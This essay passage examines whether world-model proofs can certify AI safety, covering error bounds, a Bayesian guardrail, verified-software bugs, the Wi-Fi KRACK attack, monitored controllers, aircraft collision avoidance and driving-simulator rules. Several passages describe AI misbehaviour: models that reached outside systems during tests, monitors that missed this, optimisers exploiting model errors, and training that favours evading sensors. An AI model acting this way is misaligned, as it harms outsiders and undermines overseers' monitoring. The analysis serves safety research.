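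These calculations also assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli point out that if the probability of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. A 95-year record of a hospital or a power grid would mostly describe equipment no longer in use.

### What a conservation law adds

Engineers trust some models without billions of trials because they know something about the system's structure. Suppose an AI system controls the pumps that fill a reservoir with a surface of 1,000 square metres, and the pumps deliver at most 2 cubic metres per second. Because mass is conserved, the water level can rise by at most 2 millimetres per second. This limit applies in every state of the reservoir, including states nobody has observed. Centuries of work on all kinds of systems support conservation of mass.

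We cannot tell from the law whether the drawings omit a second inlet or how fast rain can fall. But doubts like the one about the inlet do not build up with every step, because if there is no second inlet now, there will be none at the millionth step unless somebody builds one.

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, describes this kind of doubt for software. He takes up an idea of Bev Littlewood's, that assessors should estimate the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Since a perfect program cannot fail, the probability of failure is at most the probability that the program is imperfect. The same reasoning carries over to a world model. If q is the probability that one of its structural assumptions is false, then

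P(harm) ≤ q + δ + nε

where ε now covers only what can go wrong afresh at each step, such as a sensor fault. A q of 1 in 1,000 takes a tenth of a percentage point off the guarantee, whether the system runs for an hour or for a decade.

The weakness of this approach is that q is a judgement. Rushby treats the probability of perfection as an assessor's degree of belief, based on evidence about the design and how people checked it. He notes that misunderstood requirements and assumptions seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, a problem he considers outside the scope of formal verification. Those assumptions are most of what an assessor has to judge in a world model. Two competent engineers could inspect the same reservoir and reasonably disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of a forgotten pipe.

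A further result from Rushby helps justify claims of very low failure probability. In an aircraft, a complex system may do the work while a much simpler monitor checks for unsafe behaviour and triggers a recovery. Engineers can multiply the complex system's probability of failure by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. They cannot simply multiply the two failure rates, because the same circumstances may cause both to fail. If the system's probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 and the monitor's probability of being imperfect is 1 in 1,000, the combined figure is 1 in 10 million, which is too low to establish by testing. The same method could apply to a runtime monitor with a trustworthy fallback, provided the monitor is simple enough for perfection to be a credible claim. The assessor also has to allow for a mistake that affects both estimates.

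### Do shorter certificates help?

The limited certification periods that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest do not reduce the cumulative risk if every certificate relies on the same model, because proving the same theorem again every hour provides no new information about the world. With an ε of one in a million, a one-hour certificate carries a guarantee of 99.6%. Over 11.6 days, or 278 such certificates, the combined guarantee is 0.9964 to the power of 278, which is about 37%, the same as for a single certificate covering the whole period.

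Renewing certificates helps only if someone also checks the model, and how much it helps depends on how the model goes wrong. Suppose a change that makes the model false happens on average once every 1,000 hours. If the change does harm immediately, as when a pipe bursts, the probability of harm over 1,000 hours is 63%, however short a period each certificate covers.

Now suppose that the change does no harm at first, but harm then occurs at a rate of about 1% per hour. The probability of harm over 1,000 hours is 59% if nobody checks the model, 10% if a perfect daily check catches any change and engineers correct the model, and 0.5% if they do this hourly. For errors of this kind, the total risk is roughly proportional to the time between checks, so more frequent checks are worthwhile.

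A real check will miss some changes, and it has to measure the things that might have changed. For the reservoir, it could compare the rise in the water level with the metered inflow, which would reveal an extra source of water that a comparison of the model with last year's data would miss.

Short periods also require a safe way to stop. Engineers sometimes use a design in which an advanced controller may act only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. The proof about the advanced controller then only has to cover the next few steps. But the system relies on the model of what the backup can do at every step, so errors in that model still accumulate.

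### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from a large collection of models, which they call theories, instead of a single model. They assume that one of the theories is true, but not that anyone knows which. Anyone who always uses the highest estimate of harm from these theories will therefore never underestimate the danger. To avoid too much caution over far-fetched harms, they include only theories that the data leave plausible.

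Plausibility is the Bayesian posterior probability. Each theory τ has a prior probability P(τ), and after data D its posterior is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ), so theories that predicted the data well gain weight. If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, the true theory eventually outweighs all the others. From some point on, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the real one. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes, and an AI system that acts on its surroundings does not observe independent draws.

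Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second bound without that assumption. A guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if any kept theory gives a probability of harm above a threshold C. Suppose α is less than η × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the prior of the true theory and η is a small probability that the user chooses. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every step.

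The proof relies on the fact that data are seldom strong evidence against the theory that generated them. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below η times its prior is at most η. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is larger than α. Because the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then passes the test and the guardrail keeps it.

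The failure probability η applies once to the whole run, however long, much like Rushby's one-off doubt about a design. But the guardrail permits a risk of harm up to the threshold C at each action, so the total risk over n actions is at most η + nC. Bengio and colleagues note that a 10% risk at each step becomes 93% over 25 steps. Over a million steps, keeping nC to 0.1% again requires a threshold of one in a billion. Here, though, such a figure can be calculated from the theories, as it can from a physical law, without counting three billion trials.

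The paper's small simulation measured how much reward an agent loses to caution. The agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a set level counted as an "explosion" and ended the game. The true theory was always among the 1,024 possible ones. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At middling values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all the theories. To get the theorem's guarantee with η at 5%, α would have to be below about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end of the range.

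The bound holds only if the true theory is in the collection from the start, with a prior above zero. If it is missing and the observations are independent draws, the posterior concentrates on the theories that fit the data best overall. Those theories can still be badly wrong about a rare kind of harm that barely appears in the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest that partial theories, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong, could remove the need for one complete and correct model, but they leave this as an open problem.

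Even if the collection includes the true theory, the data may not identify it. For example, one theory may predict when harm happens, and another when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data is collected. A small enough α keeps both, so the guardrail can block a first attempt to tamper with the sensors, provided tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

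Exact posteriors are usually infeasible to compute, so Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate them, and point to recent work that does this for causal structures and for language models. But a network's estimates contain errors, which the theorem does not cover. If the network has some probability ε of underestimating an action's risk at each step, the nε term returns, and someone has to find evidence for that ε. Random trials may not provide it, because the agent proposing the actions could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

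## Effects the model leaves out and errors that get exploited

A bound on accumulated error is useful only if somebody can estimate how often the model is wrong. This estimate is hard to make when the error comes from something nobody thought to include in the model. It is also hard when an AI system searches for the best plan, because the search can make a rare error frequent.

### Three ways to flood a reservoir

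In the reservoir example, the water's surface covers 1,000 square metres, and the pumps can raise its level by at most 2 millimetres per second. Suppose an AI system runs the pumps under a certificate proving that the level never passes the brim, at 5 metres. Three faults in the model could still lead to a flood.

One kind of error is a *wrong parameter*, a quantity that the model includes but with a false value. For example, if a new wall has reduced the surface to 800 square metres, the level can rise by 2.5 millimetres per second.

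Another is a *missing causal pathway*, or unmodelled effect. An old storm drain that isn't on any of the drawings adds 1 cubic metre per second in heavy rain.

Even a model that is perfect for the place it describes can also do harm through a *false assumption about where the system is running*. Suppose a contractor installs the controller at another reservoir with the same pumps but a surface of only 400 square metres. The level there can rise by 5 millimetres per second.

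A proof does not detect any of these faults, because the verifier's inputs do not include the real reservoir. Two reservoirs with the same policy and model therefore get the same certificate, even if one of them floods.

The remedies differ, though. Engineers can give an uncertain surface area a range of values, which reduces performance somewhat. They cannot do this for the storm drain, because the model has no variable for it. They could add a term for unknown inflow up to some limit, which would cover any forgotten pipe whose flow stays below it, but they would need evidence for the limit. Better data about the original reservoir would not help with the misplaced controller. Somebody has to check, at installation and after every change, that the site is the one in the model.

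### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Outsiders have looked for such faults in formally verified software, and their findings give some evidence of how often the faults occur. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several servers and keeps their data consistent when machines crash or networks lose messages. The team read the code and specifications, and tested the programs with a tool that disturbed the network and the file system.

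They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified code to the operating system, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Two were in specifications and three in the tools around the verifier. In more than eight months, the team found no bugs in the protocols, which are the hard part and the subject of the proofs.

All three faults from the reservoir have counterparts here. Verdi's buffer was too small for the data a server needed after missing about 200 requests, and the developers fixed this by increasing the number that set its size. Verdi could also crash when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the program ran out of a kind of memory the proof did not represent. Chapar used algorithms designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets.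 A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update again and overwrite newer data.

A bug in IronFleet's build program caused it to report any program as verified when the prover crashed, including programs that asserted something false. The build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the first message, so it missed a later message about the crash. The prover had crashed because the download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. A gatekeeper could fail the same way, but this is less likely if it requires a complete proof and checks it, since a crashed prover produces no proof.

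One of the specification bugs was partly a disagreement about what the specification should cover. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against executing a duplicated request, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers answered that their definition of correctness had never included that protection, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Two governments could have the same argument about a safety specification after an accident.

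The verified systems had no protocol bugs, which is good evidence that proofs work where people apply them. In contrast, the team counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a verified component can fail only if a programming mistake coincides with a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. They also cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, only 11 of them in a verified compiler.

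The study cannot provide a failure rate, because it covers only three prototypes and nobody knows how many bugs the team missed. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare total bug counts because the unverified systems had far more features and users. The code at the boundary also came to only a few hundred lines in a typical system, so a determined team can read it all. The boundary of a model of a river or a hospital includes everything the modellers left out, which is too much for anyone to review.

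Some of the team's testing methods might still carry over. Their toolkit concentrates on the assumptions at the boundary and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One technique deliberately damages a program and checks that the verifier rejects it. Auditors of a world model could similarly design a controller they know is dangerous and see whether it gets a certificate. If it does, the model or the specification is missing something. The test only covers dangers the auditors already know about, but it would catch a model that omits one of them.

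### A Wi-Fi proof that stayed true

The WPA2 protocol encrypts traffic on most Wi-Fi networks. In 2005 researchers published proof sketches for the core of its handshake, the exchange in which a device and a router agree on a key. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the encryption also had a security proof, and that for over a decade the only known attack was guessing the password. He and Frank Piessens then found an attack that didn't require the password.

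The handshake has four messages. When the device receives the third, it installs the new key, starts numbering its packets from 0, and then confirms the installation with the fourth message. It encrypts each packet using the key and the packet's number, and the encryption is secure only if the device never uses the same number twice with the same key.

The attacker blocks that fourth message. The router gets no reply to its third message, so it sends it again, as the standard requires. The device then reinstalls the same key and restarts its packet numbering from 0, so packets with different contents now share a number. If the attacker knows what one of them contains, he can work out the other.

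The attack exposed no mistake in either proof. The key stays secret throughout, consistent with the handshake proof, and the encryption is secure as long as the packet numbers don't repeat. Both models left out the connection between the handshake and the encryption, through which a repeated handshake message resets those numbers. Because the flaw was in the standard, devices that followed it correctly were vulnerable too. Similarly, if states certified their systems against one shared world model, anything it left out would be missing from every certification.

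Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures to the flaw, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers published new variants of the attack that got past both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's. They concluded that somebody should model the protocol formally.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, analysed WPA2 with an automated prover. Their model combines the handshakes, the encryption and a power-saving sleep mode, which opens another route to the attack even though it seems unrelated to security. They dropped the usual assumption of perfect encryption and let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. Without countermeasures, the known attacks appear in the model. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with some of the later countermeasures in place, the keys stay secret and the handshake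 authenticates the parties.

That is a point in favour of formal models, since patches approved on informal arguments had failed. But Cremers and colleagues knew which attacks their model had to reproduce, while the 2005 proofs were written without that knowledge. Their result also concerns the protocol's design, so a manufacturer's code can still contain other errors. This is a single case, famous because the protocol failed, so we can't infer from it how often proofs leave out an effect of this kind.

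### A test environment that was online

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its AI models got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet.

Nobody had formally certified those environments, but a certificate would not have shown that outside systems were safe. In a model with no outside connection, no action can affect an outside system, so every policy is provably harmless to outsiders. The proof would have been short and valid, but it would have rested on one false premise about where the system was running.

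Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. It also partly blames the models' behaviour, because they tended to disregard evidence that their surroundings were real. The mistaken assumption of isolation is more instructive for validating world models. Whether a computer is connected to the internet is about as easy to check as any fact about the world, yet specialists at the company and its testing partner got it wrong. Most facts about a power grid or an epidemic are harder to check.

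### Why optimisation makes errors worse

In the power-line example, where the model overlooks the effect of heat, the gatekeeper accepts any proposal to route up to 20 megawatts (MW) more over the line, but only proposals up to 10 MW are safe. If proposals were chosen at random between 0 and 20 MW, half would do no harm. But an AI system that earns money for each megawatt will propose 20 every time, and the line then overloads whenever demand rises at all. The system doesn't have to know about the heat or intend any damage, because the error makes the gatekeeper accept the most profitable plan even though it is unsafe.

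This undermines estimates of a model's error rate based on ordinary operation. Suppose auditors test the model on randomly chosen plans and find that it wrongly approves 1 in 1,000. A system that considers 1,000 independent plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one of these, and with 10,000 plans it is almost certain to. Ignoring a hazard often takes fewer resources than guarding against it, so the wrongly approved plan may well look like the best one.

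In a well-known early demonstration, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network on 10,000 episodes of random play to imitate a scene from the computer game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model and moved it to the real game. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

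In some early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks worked only in the learned model. To make them harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
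|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random scores about 210 in the real game, so at low temperatures a controller with a nearly perfect score in the model did no better than chance in the real game. Exploitation explains only part of that gap. At a temperature of 0.10 the model is also missing an effect, since its monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does, and there was nothing to learn. Adding randomness by raising the temperature brought the two scores closer together and, up to a point, improved the real one. At 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the model, which had become harder than the game. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 around the best average.

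Adding noise resembles over-approximation because the controller has to cope with more than it will face in the real game, but it comes without a guarantee. Ha and Schmidhuber chose the temperature by trying the controllers in the real game, which can't be done safely with a controller that might cause a national blackout.

### Exploitable models in theory and in 2026

A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that the problem is general. The paper calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. Suppose that policies can vary continuously, and that their scores are not all equal, either in the model or in reality. Then the model is exploitable unless every pair of policies has the same ranking in the model as in reality.

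The idea behind the proof is to treat a policy as a point in space that can move a little in any direction. If some direction raises the score in the model but lowers it in reality, a small step that way produces a policy that ranks higher than the original in the model but is actually worse. This can be avoided only if both scores rise in the same directions everywhere, in which case the rankings are identical. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

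Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead a planner can look without a large one. Let ε be the largest error in the model's probabilities at any step, as before, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Call a reversal large if the model prefers one policy by more than g while reality prefers the other by more than g. No large reversal is possible if the planning horizon H, roughly the number of future steps that count, satisfies

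H < √(g/ε)

With an ε of one in a million and g equal to a single step's maximum reward, the safe horizon is about 1,000 steps. A horizon of a million steps would need an ε of about one in a trillion. The error grows with the square of the horizon because a mistake can happen at any of H steps and can then affect the rewards at up to H later steps.

The theorem is less damaging to guaranteed-safe AI than the paper's title suggests. It applies to models that give one probability distribution for each action, and it concerns the ranking of policies by total reward. A sound over-approximation can rank plans badly, for instance by rejecting the best one, and still never approve an unsafe one. The theorem does show that a model with small prediction errors is not automatically safe to optimise against.

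Experiments with learned models of robots show the same weakness in practice. *GroundedDream* (2026) ran versions of a robot policy from several stages of training in learned world models and in a conventional simulator, using the same starting positions. Two of the learned models overestimated the policies' success, by the most for the weakest versions. A model trained mainly on successful demonstrations has few examples of failure to learn from. A gatekeeper using such a model would be most lenient towards the weakest systems, which need the most scrutiny. The paper's own model came much closer to the simulator's results on all three tasks, but the simulator is itself only an approximation of reality.

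*WoVR* (2026) describes how, during training, errors build up over long imagined runs until the model shows the robot completing a task it would really have failed. The policy then learns to aim for the imaginary success. The paper's remedy is to start some runs close to the critical moments, especially those where the policy has been failing, so that errors have fewer steps to build up.

There is also encouraging evidence. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy for a ten-hero battle game only in a learned model, in imagined runs of 1,400 time steps, and the policy won 70.2% of its real games from one side of the map. Repeatedly retraining the model on the policy's latest real games accounted for about 9 percentage points of that win rate. According to the paper, "a world model is wrong where the policy goes", so new data help most there. Real games cost almost nothing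 to run, but to repair a model of a power grid in this way, operators would have to let the policy act on the real grid before they had a model good enough to certify it.

### One cycle of a monitored controller

Engineers have long had methods for coping with models that may be wrong. The *simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, keeps a simpler backup controller ready behind an advanced one. *ModelPlex*, by the computer scientists Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, takes a verified model, derives the checks that a monitor should make during operation, and proves that those checks are correct.

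For the reservoir, suppose a sensor reports the level every 10 seconds and the pumps take up to 20 seconds to stop. The fallback is to stop the pumps. Every 10 seconds, the following happens:

1. The monitor compares the new level with the previous one. The model allows a rise of at most 20 millimetres in 10 seconds, so a larger rise means that reality has departed from the model, and the fallback takes over.
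2. The AI system proposes a pump setting.
3. A second check asks whether the fallback would still work after another 10 seconds at that setting. At full power the level could rise 20 mm before the next reading and 40 mm more while the pumps stop, so full power is allowed only up to 4.94 metres.
4. If the proposal passes, it goes to the pumps. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

As long as every step passes, the model allows the run so far, and the proof covers it. ModelPlex can also make the check in step 3 stricter by requiring the proposal to be safe even if reality departs from the model by a set amount before the next reading.

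If the forgotten storm drain opens while the pumps are running at full power, the level rises by 3 millimetres per second. If this happens when the level is at 3 metres, the next reading is 30 millimetres higher, the monitor raises the alarm and the pumps stop. The drain alone would take about another half hour to fill the reservoir, which may be long enough for somebody to find the drain.

If the drain opens at 4.93 metres, the monitor also works, but the reservoir still floods. The next reading is 4.96 metres, and the level rises another 6 centimetres while the pumps stop, to 2 centimetres above the brim. After that, the drain keeps adding water. Stopping the pumps is a safe fallback only if the reservoir has no other inflow, which is the same false assumption the controller depended on. A large enough spillway would be better because it removes water from any source. In general, a fallback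 should need fewer assumptions about the world than the system it replaces.

The monitor can also miss the drain altogether. If the pumps are running at half power, the drain and the pumps together raise the level by 2 millimetres per second, which is within the model's range. The wider a model's ranges, the more errors like this a monitor will miss. No harm has happened yet, and a flow meter on the pumps would reveal the drain.

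### Would a real guarantee need a monitor?

Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea, and his remark that a real guarantee would make monitors pointless is a criticism of the guarantee. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he makes a related complaint that a proof based on a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

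His objection would defeat an unconditional guarantee, but a certificate is conditional on the model, so it is consistent to believe the certificate and still monitor whether its condition holds. An engineer can fully trust the load calculation for a bridge and still want to weigh the lorries. The proof also improves the monitor by identifying the assumptions that matter, which ModelPlex turns into checks.

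His argument about what the figure on the certificate means is stronger. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of the model's structural assumptions is false. If the monitor and the fallback would prevent the harm in nine such cases out of ten, the possibility of a false assumption adds 1 in 10,000 to the total risk. But "nine out of ten" is a judgement about errors nobody has thought of, and it can't be derived from a proof. In the online exchange with Hatfield-Dodds, one researcher who works on guaranteed-safe AI conceded that "guaranteed" is the wrong word if the approach is one imperfect layer among several.

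The Wi-Fi case suggests that threat modelling and proof serve different purposes. A person noticed that a key could be reinstalled, which no prover working on the old models would have found. Even after people knew of the threat, two informally justified patches failed, and people could then use a formal model to show which countermeasures were enough.

### Deviations that show too late

A monitor is useful only if the deviation shows up in something it measures, early enough for the fallback to work. A fast system may leave very little time. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the grid collapsed within seconds. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, are irreversible, so detecting their consequences comes too late. Only a check before the action can help in these cases, and that check has to rely on the model.

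Some deviations look like normal operation. A Wi-Fi device under attack receives the third handshake message twice, which also happens when the network loses a packet. The old models allowed the repeated message, so a monitor built from them would not have raised an alarm. An attacker who only reads the traffic leaves no other trace on the device.

The evidence can also be in the records for months before anyone recognises it. Anthropic found three of its incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, but the scan missed a fourth, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered only in August. When the company later tested several types of monitor on the incidents, its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because it concluded from that reasoning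 that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on a system's own account of its environment can repeat that system's mistakes.

Training that penalises an AI system every time a monitor raises an alarm favours plans that raise none, whether because they are safe or because they do their damage where there is no sensor. Developers can reduce this pressure by keeping some monitors out of training. They would also have to resist retraining the system against those monitors after the first alarm.

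## Models of physical systems

Physics offers the best hope of a model that is accurate even in situations nobody has observed. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strongest version of this claim in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define formal guardrails on what an AI system may do, and that this is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. Both later co-authored Dalrymple's position paper.

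### Known laws and unmeasured particles

In a 2024 online exchange, Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Steve Omohundro answered with the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that we already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, namely the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. These theories may fail near black holes, in the early universe, or at energies above roughly 10^11 electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, roughly ten billion times below that limit.

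Dickson replied that a prediction requires not only the laws but also the initial conditions, meaning the state of everything relevant at the start, and enough computing power to work out what follows. A glass of water contains about 8 × 10^24 molecules, and nobody can measure them all. The computation becomes infeasible with far fewer molecules than that. An exact quantum description of n particles with two states each can take 2^n numbers, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

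Others in the exchange argued over how much this matters, using the freezing of water as an example. One pointed out that physicists simplify in steps and know what each step leaves out. They ignore the gravity between molecules when calculating a freezing point, for instance, because it is far too weak to make a difference. A sceptic answered that the simplifications vary by application and that people often fill the gaps with values from experiments. The sceptic added that engineers overbuild things to damp the effects they cannot model.

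A safety proof can use overbuilding or bounds that ignore individual particles. In the earlier reservoir example, conservation of mass limits how fast the water level can rise however the molecules move, so there is no need to simulate them. The initial conditions reduce to a few checkable facts, such as whether there is a second inlet.

Dickson's objection still holds where no such bound exists or where the only available bound is too loose to be useful. In those cases, Omohundro answers that people can choose what they build. He wants to verify only systems that engineers have designed to be provably safe. He concedes that the transition would be hard, because most existing infrastructure wasn't designed that way.

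### Collision avoidance in the air

The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X is a real example of a safety system that people optimised against a model and then checked with proofs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it as the successor to TCAS. Airliners carry TCAS, which dates from the 1970s, to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) credits TCAS with preventing several mid-air collisions.

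Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built the world model from US radar recordings. Their *encounter models* describe statistically how aircraft fly as they approach each other, including their height, speed, turns and climbs. A computer can sample from these models to generate millions of realistic near misses, far more than anyone could record.

The developers of ACAS X used a program to compute its rules instead of writing them by hand. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerts and changes of advice. The program used a simple probabilistic model of how aircraft move and worked backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each combination of relative height, climb rates and time remaining, it found the advice with the lowest expected total penalty. The aircraft carries the results as a large table. The developers tested the table in simulated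 encounters and adjusted the penalties until it performed well.

Since optimisation tends to exploit a model's errors, such a table needs an independent check. A team led by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin compared the advice with a non-probabilistic model. They worked out the geometric conditions under which advice is certain to prevent a collision, given stated assumptions about the pilot and the other aircraft, and used a theorem prover to prove the conditions correct.

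The assumed pilot response can determine whether a model predicts a near collision. In a hypothetical encounter, two aircraft at the same height will meet in 12 seconds, and one pilot is advised to climb. Designers commonly assume that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. It then passes 136 feet above the other aircraft, outside the 100-foot vertical threshold for a near collision. If the pilot takes 8 seconds to react, the gap is only 61 feet. If the other aircraft also starts to climb, there may be no gap.

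*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates one of the resulting theorems. If the encounter starts inside the region where the current advice is safe, and the system gives new advice only when the encounter is inside the region where the new advice is safe, then no collision happens, however often the cycle of advice, acceleration and movement repeats.

When Jeannin's team compared these regions with the version of ACAS X then in development, they found cases where the table gave advice that their theorem did not support. These conflicts are not always mistakes in the table, because two aircraft can already be too close for any advice to meet the conditions. But they show developers which cases to examine, and random sampling might not have found those cases in any reasonable time.

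The early proofs assumed the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* drops this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre too. This model is sounder, but proving anything about it required a different logic.

None of these models covers everything that happens in a cockpit. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The physics of the encounter was simple, and following TCAS's instructions would have separated the aircraft, but a model of the geometry leaves out the crew's decision to obey the controller.

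The FAA's programme assessed ACAS X using encounters modelled on US traffic. Because traffic patterns differ in Europe, researchers in SESAR, the EU's air-traffic programme, ran the logic through encounters modelled on European radar data. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, then published a joint technical standard in 2018, and the International Civil Aviation Organization later added ACAS X to its own standards.

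The two sides accepted the same product without having to agree on one model of the airspace, because each could test the product on data it trusted. However, they were allies with a long history of joint aviation standards, and neither had much to gain from collisions between the other's aircraft.

### Judging a driving simulator

Far more can interfere on roads than in open sky, and regulators there have asked whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible, not for proofs. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) approved rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

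WP.29 had already set out such an assessment in an annex to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance and came from the UN commission that hosts the forum. Most of the annex consists of recommendations, with "should" in place of "shall". Its steps are easiest to follow with an example, here an invented simulation of an emergency stop from 50 km/h:

1. The manufacturer stores every version of the simulator that produced data for certification. It records where its own data came from and documents the training of its staff.
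2. It describes what the simulator is for, which assumptions it makes, and how far its results may differ from real ones. Say it allows 5% on stopping distance.
3. It ranks the models inside the simulator by how much they influence the driving system and how serious a mistake would be. Brakes rank high and need the full assessment. The assessor may decide about middling cases, and the least critical models are exempt.
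4. It checks the code for errors, estimates rounding and similar numerical errors, and varies the inputs to find the ones that matter most. Tyre grip turns out to matter a great deal. (The annex calls this step verification, although it concerns the simulator's code and not the safety of the car.)
5. It runs the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track. The simulated car stops in 13.8 metres and the real one in 14.3, which is within 5%.
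6. It carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the result. If braking varies between 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance varies between 12.1 and 16.1 metres, and the manufacturer adds a safety margin to allow for that.
7. An assessor audits the documents and may test the complete simulator. If virtual and physical results disagree too much, the assessor can ask for the tests again.

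The manufacturer defines the tolerance and chooses the scenarios, while the assessor, who acts for a national approval authority, mainly reviews what the manufacturer has written. The annex also recommends that assessors not substitute their own judgement of the staff's expertise for the manufacturer's. This arrangement deserves some suspicion, because regulators also relied on Boeing's own analysis when they approved the 737 MAX.

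Step 6 comes closest to what a guaranteed-safe certificate requires. The annex also calls for the uncertainty in the model's structure, which can be assessed by comparing different ways of modelling the same thing. But a braking range of 6 to 8 metres per second squared covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. On ice, braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the car would need 64 metres to stop. The procedure does not ensure that the model is an over-approximation, and the annex calls only for enough scenarios to give confidence that the simulator will behave the same way in others.

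Models that each pass their own tests can still give inaccurate results when combined. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five frameworks for assessing simulations, including the EU's regulation on automated vehicles, and finds that all five are designed for single models. A driving simulator combines models of the sensors, the weather, the road and the car. Their errors can compound, for example if the camera model is a little too sharp in fog and the brake model a little too strong on wet roads. Regulation 171 lists the integrated system among the things a manufacturer may validate, but it gives no method for combining the separate results.

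The 2026 rules keep this general approach. A late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. It appears in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks the forum's documents. Elliot London, who works for a company that sells driving simulators, notes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft sets no fixed level of fidelity and requires quality in proportion to the risk. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an article by another vendor, Foretellix, quotes a requirement for "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions beyond those the system is meant for. Limiting the requirement to foreseeable conditions is sensible, since nobody can test for the rest, but unmodelled effects can still arise in the conditions nobody foresaw.

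### What states must accept from one another

WP.29 produced two parallel texts because its members belong to different treaties. The United States and China are parties to a 1998 agreement but not to the 1958 one, under which governments approve vehicle types before sale.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Status in December 2026 | Awaiting the end of an objection period | Established on 24 June 2026 |
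| Must a state recognise foreign approvals? | Yes, if it applies the regulation | No |

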